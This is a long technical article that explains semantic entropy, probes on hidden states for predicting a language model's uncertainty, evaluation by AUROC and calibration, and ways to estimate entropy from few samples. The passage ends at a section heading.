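# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states instead of repeated sampling

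## What sampling measures and why it is expensive

A large language model writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the text alone gives a reader little warning. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number for how far to trust it. One effective way to get that number is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Consistent answers suggest that the model has learned the fact and isn't guessing. But generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. An approach that needs less computation uses the numbers the model computes while producing a single answer to try to predict how well the ten answers would have agreed.

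### Layers, hidden states and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector that one layer produces for one token is called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers, so a twenty-token question produces 640 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state for the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

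Ordinary use throws the hidden states away once the answer is out. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself fixed. The commonest kind is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

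A probe that computes a weighted sum of the values in one of Llama 2 7B's hidden states has 4,097 learned numbers, compared with about seven billion in the model. If the probe's output tracks some property on questions outside its training set, the hidden state contains information about that property that a weighted sum can extract. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained such probes to predict how much a model's sampled answers would disagree.

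The term "single pass" is slightly loose, because the model runs once for every token it writes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, applies it to any score that needs only one generated answer or one forward run. A probe can read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or after the model has written the one answer the user would get anyway.

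### Why the probability of a sentence is the wrong number

Multiplying the probabilities a model already assigns to each token, given the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole answer. A low value doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain, because it is the probability of one particular wording. Even if a model consistently answers that the capital of France is Paris, its probability is divided among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Length lowers the value further, because each additional token multiplies it by a number below one, so full sentences look less certain than single words.

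Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use entropy to show how different wordings of the same answer can make a model seem more uncertain than it is. Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads; with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats, which reflects real uncertainty about which city is correct. If the model instead gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over wordings is still 0.94 nats, but the first two answers mean the same thing. Combining them gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

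### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so the procedure estimates the entropy from samples.

Estimating uncertainty by repeated sampling begins with drawing N answers to the same question, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Higher values flatten the next-token probabilities, making unlikely tokens more common.

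The next step is to group the answers by meaning, using two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse fails, so the two do not count as the same answer. A separate language model judges each pair. Its input includes the question, because the word "Paris" is not a statement by itself. The first answer starts a group. Each later answer is compared with one member of each existing group. It joins a group if entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts its own.

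What remains is arithmetic. If group k holds n_k of the N answers and there are K groups, then

p_k = n_k / N  and  H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, summed over the K groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about a composer's birthplace ten times, and six answers mean Vienna, three mean Prague and one means Brno. The frequencies p are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the three meanings, which is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and would reach the maximum for ten samples, ln 10 or about 2.30, if every answer had a different meaning.

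In the probe paper, Kossen and colleagues correctly describe p_k in words as the fraction of generations in the group, but their formula divides by K, the number of groups, instead of N, the number of generations. In the birthplace example, code that follows this formula would give "frequencies" of 2, 1 and one third, and an entropy of −1.02. The entropy of a distribution over groups can't be negative.

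Counting answers is the later and simpler version of the method. Kuhn and colleagues originally added up the model's probabilities for the sentences in each group, then averaged the negative logarithms of the group probabilities with equal weight, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this average is 1.34, well above the true entropy of 0.90. The journal version, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), rescales the group probabilities to sum to one and weights each logarithm by its own probability. It also introduces the counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, for models that provide only text, and finds that it performs about as well.

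The two papers also tested the method on different models and tasks. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, an early family of open models, and mostly short answers. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, ten samples from the largest model they ran contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Farquhar and colleagues used chat models and sentence-length answers on five datasets, including biomedical questions and school arithmetic. They also tested the method on biographies written by GPT-4, which they split into 150 claims. To score each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer and sampled new answers to them.

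### The errors it is meant to catch

"Hallucination" had come to cover almost any false output. In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues focus on one kind, which they call confabulation, where an answer is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, the model sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Sampling exposes this kind of error because the answer varies between samples.

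Semantic entropy does not detect errors that the model repeats. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception from its training data may give the same false answer ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then zero, just as it would be for a fact the model knows.

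How much this matters depends on what share of a model's errors are stable, which the method cannot measure. The published scores give a rough indication. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy against all wrong answers, including those the model repeats consistently, and it still beat methods that can in principle detect both kinds of error. They infer that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in the models they studied. Those models date from 2023, and the inference may not hold for models trained differently.

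### Scoring the scores

Nearly every comparison in this field uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect risk score gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

Four answers are enough to compute one. Suppose two are wrong, with semantic entropies of 0.90 and 0, and two are right, with 0.33 (nine samples against one) and 0. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.90 outranks both right ones, which earns two points. The wrong answer at 0 loses to the right one at 0.33 and ties with the other, which earns half a point. The AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625, and it is the repeated error that drags it down. (The definition in Kuhn and colleagues' paper has the sentence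 backwards, with the correct answer carrying the higher uncertainty. On that reading a good method would score below 0.5.)

Grouping sampled answers by meaning improves AUROC. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings.

AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so doubling or squaring every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore measures ranking, not calibration. Calibrated scores match actual error rates, so about 20% of the answers given a 20% risk of error should be wrong. If every wrong answer scores 0.02 and every right one 0.01, the ranking is perfect, but the scores are far off as probabilities. Conversely, if a model is wrong 30% of the time, giving every answer a risk of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell one answer from another. Lamb, Ivanova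 and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticize work on semantic uncertainty for testing ranking and neglecting calibration, and they find the usual confidence measures systematically miscalibrated.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, not the probability that an answer is wrong. Finding out how often answers with an entropy of 0.90 nats are wrong requires checking the scores against answers already known to be right or wrong. A probe's output is easier to mistake for a probability of error because it lies between 0 and 1. But a probe trained to predict high semantic entropy outputs the probability that the entropy is high, and an answer can be wrong even when the entropy is low.

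The same paper shows that how well sampling scores depends on its settings. With Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy computed from counts reached an AUROC of 0.755 at temperature 1, 0.833 at temperature 0.5 and 0.849 at a temperature tuned on separate data. Kuhn and colleagues had found 0.5 best. Farquhar and colleagues, however, saw little sensitivity to the sampling scheme, perhaps because they excluded the least likely tokens before sampling, which limits the harm from a high temperature. The disagreement matters for any claim that a probe "nearly matches" sampling, because Kossen and colleagues drew their samples at temperature 1, and a better-tuned baseline might have left their probes further behind.

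### Counting the cost

Kossen and colleagues say that sampling usually takes 5 to 10 answers per question, and 5 to 10 times the computation of answering once. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. In a system that chains many model calls to finish one task, every call that needs a check requires this extra computation. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, give that as a reason for wanting estimates that take little time compared with running the model.

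The sampled answers must also be checked for entailment. Phillips and colleagues list the number of checks as the square of the number of samples. More exactly, ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 checks if no two answers agree. Fewer are needed when some answers agree, because a new answer is compared with only one member of each group. The birthplace example requires at most 24 pairs, and ten answers that all agree require nine pairs.

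The quadratic term usually matters little. The entailment model in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and they report that it compared a pair faster than the main model could generate one token. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) timed three sampling methods with Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and found that generating the answers took most of the time in each. The quadratic term matters more when the judge is a large model. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to judge their sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of people, and 90 calls to a model of that size add substantial computation.

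Drawing fewer samples reduces computation. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Google searches, Lamb and colleagues found that AUROC barely changed between 5 and 25 samples, while calibration improved up to about ten and then levelled off. Five samples might therefore be enough for someone who only needs to rank answers by uncertainty, but the model would still generate five extra answers for every one the user reads.

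Whether sampling takes too much computation depends on the use. In a University of Oxford news item, Yarin Gal, the senior author of the *Nature* study, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That seems right for a medical question, but the computation is much harder to justify for a free chatbot with millions of users. Training a probe also takes computation, and a semantic entropy probe needs sampled answers to thousands of training questions. Ou and colleagues, who include training when they compare the resources each method needs, rate such probes as more demanding than semantic entropy itself. Once trained, the probe saves computation on every question it handles without sampling.

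A probe that reads the hidden states from one pass could recover little of the signal in ten sampled answers if it predicts their disagreement badly. Even if it predicts the disagreement perfectly, it could miss every error that the model repeats across samples. A probe trained on whether answers were correct might detect some errors that sampling doesn't reveal.

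## Building a probe that predicts semantic entropy

A semantic entropy probe is trained on labels computed from the model's own samples, so nobody needs to know the right answers. Kossen and colleagues trained theirs on one or two thousand questions.

### The recipe

1. Collect questions. Kossen and colleagues took theirs from four public datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions people typed into Google). The datasets include reference answers, which this recipe doesn't need.
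2. Have the model answer each question once, always taking the most likely next token, which is known as greedy decoding. Store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Sample ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1.
4. Group the ten answers by meaning and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
5. Choose a threshold and label each question's entropy as high or low.
6. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the stored hidden state.

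On a new question, the trained probe needs only the hidden state from a single run.

Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. The 2,000 training examples for short answers require 22,000 generated answers, because each question needs ten samples and one greedy answer. Fitting the regression afterwards needs only an ordinary processor. When sampling in step 3, Kossen and colleagues chose each token from the 50 most likely, and among those from the smallest set holding 90% of the probability, which limits how much noise temperature 1 can add.

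### Dividing high entropy from low

Semantic entropy is a continuous number, but logistic regression needs two classes. Kossen and colleagues give two reasons for binarising: they ultimately want to sort answers into right and wrong, and two classes make it easier to compare the probe with one trained on correctness. They choose the threshold γ that minimises

E(γ) = Σ (H − mean of low group)² + Σ (H − mean of high group)²,

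where the first sum covers questions with entropy below γ and the second covers the rest. Regression trees use the same kind of rule to decide where to split their data. It looks for the cut that leaves each group as tightly bunched as possible.

Suppose six training questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. There are four places to cut.

| Threshold between | Low group | High group | Squared error |
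|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.33 | 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.90, 1.61, 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 0.33 and 0.90 | 0, 0, 0.33 | 0.90, 1.61, 2.30 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 and 1.61 | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90 | 1.61, 2.30 | 0.78 |
| 1.61 and 2.30 | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 | 2.30 | 1.90 |

The third cut is the best. The question at 0.90 could be the one about the composer's birthplace, which is labelled low entropy here although four samples in ten disagreed with the majority. A cut at the median would have labelled it high. "High" therefore means high relative to a particular training set, so an output of 0.8 may mean different things for two different probes.

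The exact threshold seems to matter little. When Kossen and colleagues instead put equal numbers of questions in each class, the probes did only slightly worse. Soft labels, which give a question near the threshold a value between 0 and 1, brought no improvement in early tests. For sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B, the probes did improve a little when the researchers dropped training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy to leave clearer cases. Sampling noise is also most likely to flip labels near the threshold.

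### Before the answer or after it

Step 2 doesn't specify which token to read. Kossen and colleagues tried the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, and the answer token worked slightly better.

A probe can predict how much a model's answers would disagree in meaning before any have been generated. This is plausible because semantic entropy depends on the model and the question, and is the same whichever answer the user sees. The model also computes the probabilities for the answer's first token from the hidden state at the last prompt token, and in a short answer the first token often settles the meaning.

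If a probe uses only the prompt, a system can decline a question or look something up before it starts generating an answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) later trained semantic entropy probes this way for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, and Phillips and colleagues did the same for seven models in *Semantic Self-Distillation*.

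A third option is to join the two hidden states into one long vector, as the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) does. Its documentation calls the detector a semantic entropy probe, but the training labels are "correct" and "hallucination", so it is a correctness probe. Published scores for "SEP" may therefore not be comparable, because the probes may have been trained to predict different things.

### How well the probes recover semantic entropy, and at which layers

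Kossen and colleagues tested the probes by measuring how well they separated high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones. AUROC here is the share of pairs, each with one high-entropy and one low-entropy question, that the probe ranks correctly. It doesn't depend on whether the model's answers were right. For short answers, with the probe reading the last answer token, AUROC ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 across four models and four datasets, which means the probe misordered between 5% and 30% of pairs. Because the target has only two values, these scores don't show whether the probe can tell an entropy of 1.7 from one of 2.3.

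For short answers, averaging about 15 characters, AUROC generally rose towards the later layers. For sentence-length answers, averaging about 100 characters, the best scores came more often from intermediate layers. Kossen and colleagues' explanation is that the last layers' hidden states mostly determine the next token. In a full sentence, that token often concerns grammar or wording and has little to do with whether the answer as a whole is uncertain.

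The explanation is plausible, but the layers they chose fit it badly. For their summary results, they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers that had scored well. For sentence-length answers, these were layers 74 to 78 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and 76 to 80 of 80 in Llama 3 70B, about as late as the layers used for short answers.

In newer models, the best layer for the probe is more clearly near the middle. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of seven models, using the hidden state at the last prompt token, and kept the layer whose probe was most accurate on validation questions. In six of the seven models, that layer was between half and about two thirds of the way up, such as layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The exception was Ministral 8B, where it was layer 34 of 36. No fixed rule works for all these models, so it is safer to train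 a probe at every layer and choose the best one on held-out questions. This takes little extra computation because one run of the model produces the hidden states of every layer.

### Does the probe read uncertainty?

A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains something correlated with semantic entropy. That could be uncertainty or a feature of the question that is correlated with uncertain answers. Two results from Kossen and colleagues support different explanations.

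On BioASQ, probes on Llama 2 7B scored very high even in early layers, where the model has done little of the processing that could determine whether it can answer a question. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the cause is yes-no questions, which are common in BioASQ but not in the other datasets. When the only possible meanings are yes and no, semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), so these questions nearly always count as low-entropy, and a probe can score well by recognising them.

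A detector can score well by recognising only the form of the question. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 are yes-no questions with low entropy, and the other 60 include 50 with high entropy and 10 with low. The detector gives every yes-no question a 0 and every other question a 1. Of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a high-entropy and a low-entropy question, it orders 2,000 correctly and ties on 500. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90, even though it has no information about what the model knows. Scoring the yes-no questions separately would expose this shortcut. A comparison with a baseline classifier given only the wording of the question would also expose it, along with subtler shortcuts, such as a tendency for questions about dates to have more scattered answers than questions about countries.

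The other result comes from giving the model more information about the same questions. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find, which Kossen and colleagues normally leave out. When they gave Llama 2 7B the passages, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. An entropy of 1.84 is about what six equally common meanings would give, and 0.50 is what ten samples would give if eight shared one meaning and two shared another. The probe had been trained only on questions without passages, but its outputs, which had clustered around 0.9, also moved down.

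If the probe had learned only which kinds of question produce scattered answers, its outputs should have stayed high, because the questions were the same. This is the best evidence in the paper that the probe responds to the model's state of knowledge. But the passage also makes the prompt much longer and changes its form, and either change might lower the output by itself. Adding unrelated passages would distinguish between these explanations, because the entropy should then stay high, and so should the output of a probe that detects uncertainty.

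The contrast was also extreme. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama 2 7B answers 64.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly without passages, far above the 26% in this test, perhaps because the prompts differed. Even a rather coarse detector could register a fall in entropy from 1.84 to 0.50, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the probe can detect the smaller differences between ordinary questions.

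### Linear probes and more complex ones

Kossen and colleagues used a linear probe throughout and suggested that more complex probes might work better with more training data. Researchers have since proposed many designs for reading hidden states, but mostly to predict whether an answer is correct, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well these designs would predict semantic entropy.

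The most systematic comparison favours the simple design. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested logistic regression on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The models read pairs of ready-made answers, one correct and one hallucinated. Logistic regression on the best single layer averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve alternatives improved on it. Eleven of them could be scored on the same data, and the best reached 0.890. The twelfth only applies to moving a probe between datasets. In a separate test, a small neural network on the same layer matched logistic regression to within 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

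Their explanation is geometric. They subtract the average hidden state of the correct answers from that of the hallucinated answers, which gives a single direction called the mean shift. Scoring answers only by their position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. When the direction was removed from the hidden states, the AUROC was 0.499, which is chance.

The second number is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting the difference between the two groups' averages would reduce any linear probe to chance, however the signal was spread. Once the averages are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every input a weight of zero. The comparison between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative. One direction accounts for most of the probe's performance, and the full probe does better because it uses the other directions to cancel variation along the mean shift that is unrelated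 to hallucination. Lee and colleagues recovered about 73% of the gap with another linear method that estimates more carefully how the numbers in a hidden state vary together.

Other comparisons also found little or no benefit from more complex methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), which covers models stored at reduced numerical precision, found a difference of at most 0.01 AUROC between a linear probe and a small neural network in all 12 pairs of model and dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced much of the leading detectors' performance on one dataset to a spurious correlation. After they controlled for it, those detectors did no better than linear probes. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear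 Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, modelled how each layer's hidden state follows from the previous one, separately for right and wrong answers, and built features from the results. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, these features gave an AUROC of 0.8119, compared with 0.8112 for the raw hidden states.

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) argues for more complex probes because a single hidden state, taken from one layer and one token, leaves out most of what the model computed. Its method arranges the hidden states of all layers and tokens in a grid and processes the grid as if it were an image. Showing that a neural network predicts no better than a simpler probe from the same single hidden state doesn't answer this argument, which is about the probe's input.

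Ready-made answers are also an easier test than a model's own answers. In a pilot with Qwen 2.5 7B, AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477 when Lee and colleagues applied the mean shift learned from ready-made answers to answers the model had generated. This may be because a ready-made wrong answer can differ from the right one in style as well as truth. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* found that on long financial documents, the answer text alone accounted for 80.6% of a probe's performance above baseline. The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, one of the datasets Lee and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues also found that answer length alone explained little of their result.

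Lee and colleagues' most useful finding for someone building a semantic entropy probe may be about regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting accidents of its training data. Kossen and colleagues left the penalty at their software's default. A probe that joins five layers of Llama 2 7B has 20,480 inputs but only 2,000 training examples, so the penalty matters a lot. When Lee and colleagues made it a thousand times stronger than that default, a last-layer probe's score rose from 0.889 to 0.921. Switching to the best layer raised the score to 0.957, and averaging the predictions of probes on several layers added only 0.003 more. The best setting for entropy labels may be different, but trying a few values is quick.

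### Predicting a distribution over meanings

A semantic entropy probe reduces ten sampled answers to one bit, high or low entropy. *Semantic Self-Distillation*, by Phillips and colleagues, keeps more of the information in the samples by using a small network to predict the whole distribution of the model's answers from the hidden state of the last prompt token. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that predicted distribution.

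Training starts with 32 sampled answers to each of 4,000 questions. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings near each other. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, then reduces each vector to its coordinates along the 16 directions in which the answers vary most. Each training question now has a hidden state h and 32 points, one for each answer. The points bunch together if the model always gives the same answer, and form two clumps if it sometimes answers Vienna and sometimes Prague.

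The network that learns to predict the cloud is a mixture density network. Its output is a set of numbers describing a sum of K bell-shaped Gaussian distributions:

q(z | h) = Σ π_k(h) N(z; μ_k(h), σ_k²(h)), summed over k = 1 to K.

Here z is a point in the space of meanings, and component k has weight π_k, centre μ_k and widths σ_k. The network computes these weights, centres and widths from h. Training adjusts the network to make the 32 observed points as probable as possible under the predicted mixture. The networks use at most ten components and have between 600,000 and 10 million parameters, far more than a linear probe has but a tiny fraction of the language model's total.

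Getting an entropy out of the mixture raises a difficulty, because the usual (Shannon) entropy of a sum of Gaussians generally has no exact formula, and estimating it would mean drawing samples again. Phillips and colleagues use a related measure, the Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z | h)² dz.

When answers fall into separate groups instead of a continuous space, the integral becomes the sum of the squared group probabilities. This sum is the chance that two independently drawn answers mean the same thing. For the composer's birthplace, it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so H₂ is 0.78, compared with a Shannon entropy of 0.90.

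For Gaussians the integral has an exact solution. Squaring the mixture produces products of pairs of components, and the integral of each product is itself the value of a Gaussian:

H₂ = −ln Σ_i Σ_j π_i π_j N(μ_i; μ_j, σ_i² + σ_j²).

With ten components, this sum has 100 terms, and computing it takes negligible time compared with running the language model. Pairs of components that lie close together contribute a lot to the sum and lower the entropy, while distant pairs contribute almost nothing. Two equally weighted components far apart give an entropy ln 2 higher than one component of the same width, just as an even split of ten samples between two meanings gives a semantic entropy ln 2 higher than full agreement. The entropy is useful only for ranking questions, because the absolute values for a continuous distribution depend on the scale of the space and can be negative.

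The method builds its training targets without checking pairs of answers for entailment, but it still needs entailment labels to choose which layer to read. Phillips and colleagues make that choice by training ordinary semantic entropy probes on every layer. Distance between embeddings is also less strict than two-way entailment as a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Two drug targets that differ by one letter, such as KRAS G12C and G12D, may have similar embeddings although only one of them is right.

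How well the network learns the distribution varies a lot between language models. Phillips and colleagues compared its predicted entropies with the actual spread of the sampled answers on TriviaQA, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across 16 network settings, the average correlation was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Networks that tracked the spread better were also better at predicting which answers were wrong.

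Larger networks didn't help, so Phillips and colleagues conclude that the hidden state of one token at one layer holds a limited amount of the information. Limited training data may be an equally important reason. When they joined the hidden states of the last three layers, error prediction improved slightly for Llama and Ministral but got worse for Qwen3 4B. They attribute the decline to overfitting on 4,000 questions.

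A predicted distribution can also be used to score a particular answer by its probability. This score detects answers that belong to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95 for most of the models. Its AUROC for separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones is only 0.52 to 0.62, because a typical answer can easily be wrong.

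## Making training labels by sampling, and the errors in them

Training a semantic entropy probe still requires sampling, but the developer does it once for each model rather than during use. Errors in the labels made from those samples can carry over into the probe.

### The break-even point

Phillips and colleagues drew 32 answers for each of their 4,000 training questions, or 128,000 generations in total. A service that samples ten answers for every live question reaches that number after 12,800 questions, so using a probe instead reduces total computation only if the service handles more questions than that. If five samples per live question are enough, the threshold doubles to 25,600. Kossen and colleagues used a smaller training set of 2,000 questions with ten samples each, which lowers the threshold to 2,000 live questions at ten samples each.

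A service that handles a million questions a day passes any of these numbers within an hour, but a small project may never reach them. The small project also has to make new labels whenever it changes the model, because a probe fits one model's hidden states.

Grouping the answers takes further computation. Thirty-two answers to one question can require 992 entailment checks, so 4,000 questions can require nearly four million. The mixture network of Phillips and colleagues needs 128,000 embeddings instead. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, reports 30 to 35 GPU-hours for its language model experiments and about three days on an ordinary processor for grouping the answers.

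A correctness probe needs far fewer generations, because each label takes one answer and one judgement, but someone has to supply the correct answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) got useful performance from 128 to 256 labels in *From Signals to Transfer*.

### Too few samples

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that ten samples all contain the first answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance is 59% with five samples and 3% with 32. When all the samples contain the first answer, the measured entropy is 0, although the true value is 0.33 nats.

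Averaged over all possible draws of ten, the measured entropy for this question is 0.27 nats, which is 0.06 too low. Entropy computed from sample frequencies has a downward bias, partly because rare meanings often don't appear in the sample. For K possible meanings and N samples, the shortfall is approximately

(K − 1) / (2N).

With two meanings and ten samples, this gives a shortfall of 0.05, close to the actual 0.06. The Miller–Madow correction adds the shortfall back, using the number of meanings observed because the true number is unknown. For the composer's birthplace, with three meanings in ten samples, the correction raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.00. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) gives an example in which five samples contain two distinct answers and the correction adds 0.1 nats. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies the correction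 to semantic entropy on multiple-choice questions.

The correction can change which of two questions looks more uncertain. A six-to-four split has a measured entropy of 0.67 and a split of eight, one and one has 0.64, but the correction raises them to 0.72 and 0.74. When all the samples agree, K − 1 is zero, so the correction can't fix the error in the 35% of draws that show a single answer.

The estimates also vary from one set of samples to the next. For the question with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their standard deviation is 0.21 nats, more than three times the bias. This variation probably harms a probe's labels more than the bias does. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the threshold between high and low entropy would fall by that amount too, and no label would change.

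With real models the bias can be much larger than in these examples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten-sample estimates with 100-sample estimates, which it treated as the truth. The mean squared error was 1.68 for Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions from BioASQ, so a typical error was about 1.3 nats. It was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting text. Ten samples can't give an entropy above 2.30 nats, so they always underestimate the entropy when the true value is higher. McCabe and colleagues also sampled without excluding unlikely tokens, which leaves more rare meanings for ten samples to miss. Semantic entropy calculated with the model's own probabilities showed the same underestimation.

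### Better estimates from few samples

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. The Good–Turing method, applied to sampled answers, estimates the chance that the next answer has a new meaning as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once in n samples. In the birthplace example, only Brno appears once, so the estimate is 10%. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies the observed frequencies by the remaining 90%. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that the sample would include a meaning that common, which gives rare meanings more weight. The entropy estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

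Good–Turing fails when every sample has a different meaning, because it then assigns all the probability to unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no classifications. Their estimator had the lowest error for all 20 model-dataset pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

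SENECA, the 2026 successor, estimates the total probability of unseen meanings. It tries a value m for that probability, shrinks the observed frequencies to make room for it, and calculates how much probability a sample of this size would be expected to miss. The estimate is the m that equals the calculated amount. In simulations with ten samples drawn from more than ten equally likely outcomes, the typical error fell from 1.39 nats for plain counting to 0.49. With ten or fewer outcomes, the improvement was smaller, from 0.33 to 0.25. McCabe and Huang also found that estimators with little bias tend to vary more from draw to draw.

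These improvements barely help detect wrong answers. Across five language models and six datasets, SENECA and four other corrected estimators all had a higher average AUROC than plain semantic entropy, but McCabe and Huang describe the advantage as modest. The five corrected estimators' averages were within 0.00055 of one another. A better entropy estimate often leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged, and therefore the AUROC as well. When all the sampled answers have the same meaning, SENECA gives an entropy of zero, just as plain counting does.

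A Bayesian estimate can avoid that zero. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start from a prior belief about the probabilities of the meanings, update it with the observed counts, and average the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. If there are two possible meanings and every split between them is equally likely beforehand, ten identical answers give an expected entropy of 0.25 nats.

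The method also uses the probability the model assigned to each sampled sentence. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sentences that express it. If one sampled sentence has a probability of 0.97, the entropy over two meanings can't exceed about 0.13 nats. Using these probabilities can distinguish a nearly certain answer from one with a probability of 0.9, even if all ten samples agree in both cases. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues learn a distribution for it from 200 training questions.

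The benefit is largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.737 with the Bayesian estimate and 0.670 with counting, while five gave 0.763 and 0.734. On average the method needed 59% as many samples as the original to detect errors equally well. It can also draw more samples for hard questions, continuing until the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit. (The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed.)

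Someone training a probe runs the model locally and already has the sentence probabilities. If the 59% applied to training labels, it would reduce 20,000 generations to 11,800. But Ciosek and colleagues measured error detection, not the quality of a probe's labels. They say their method can be combined with probes, but they didn't test this.

### Grouping, temperature and the threshold

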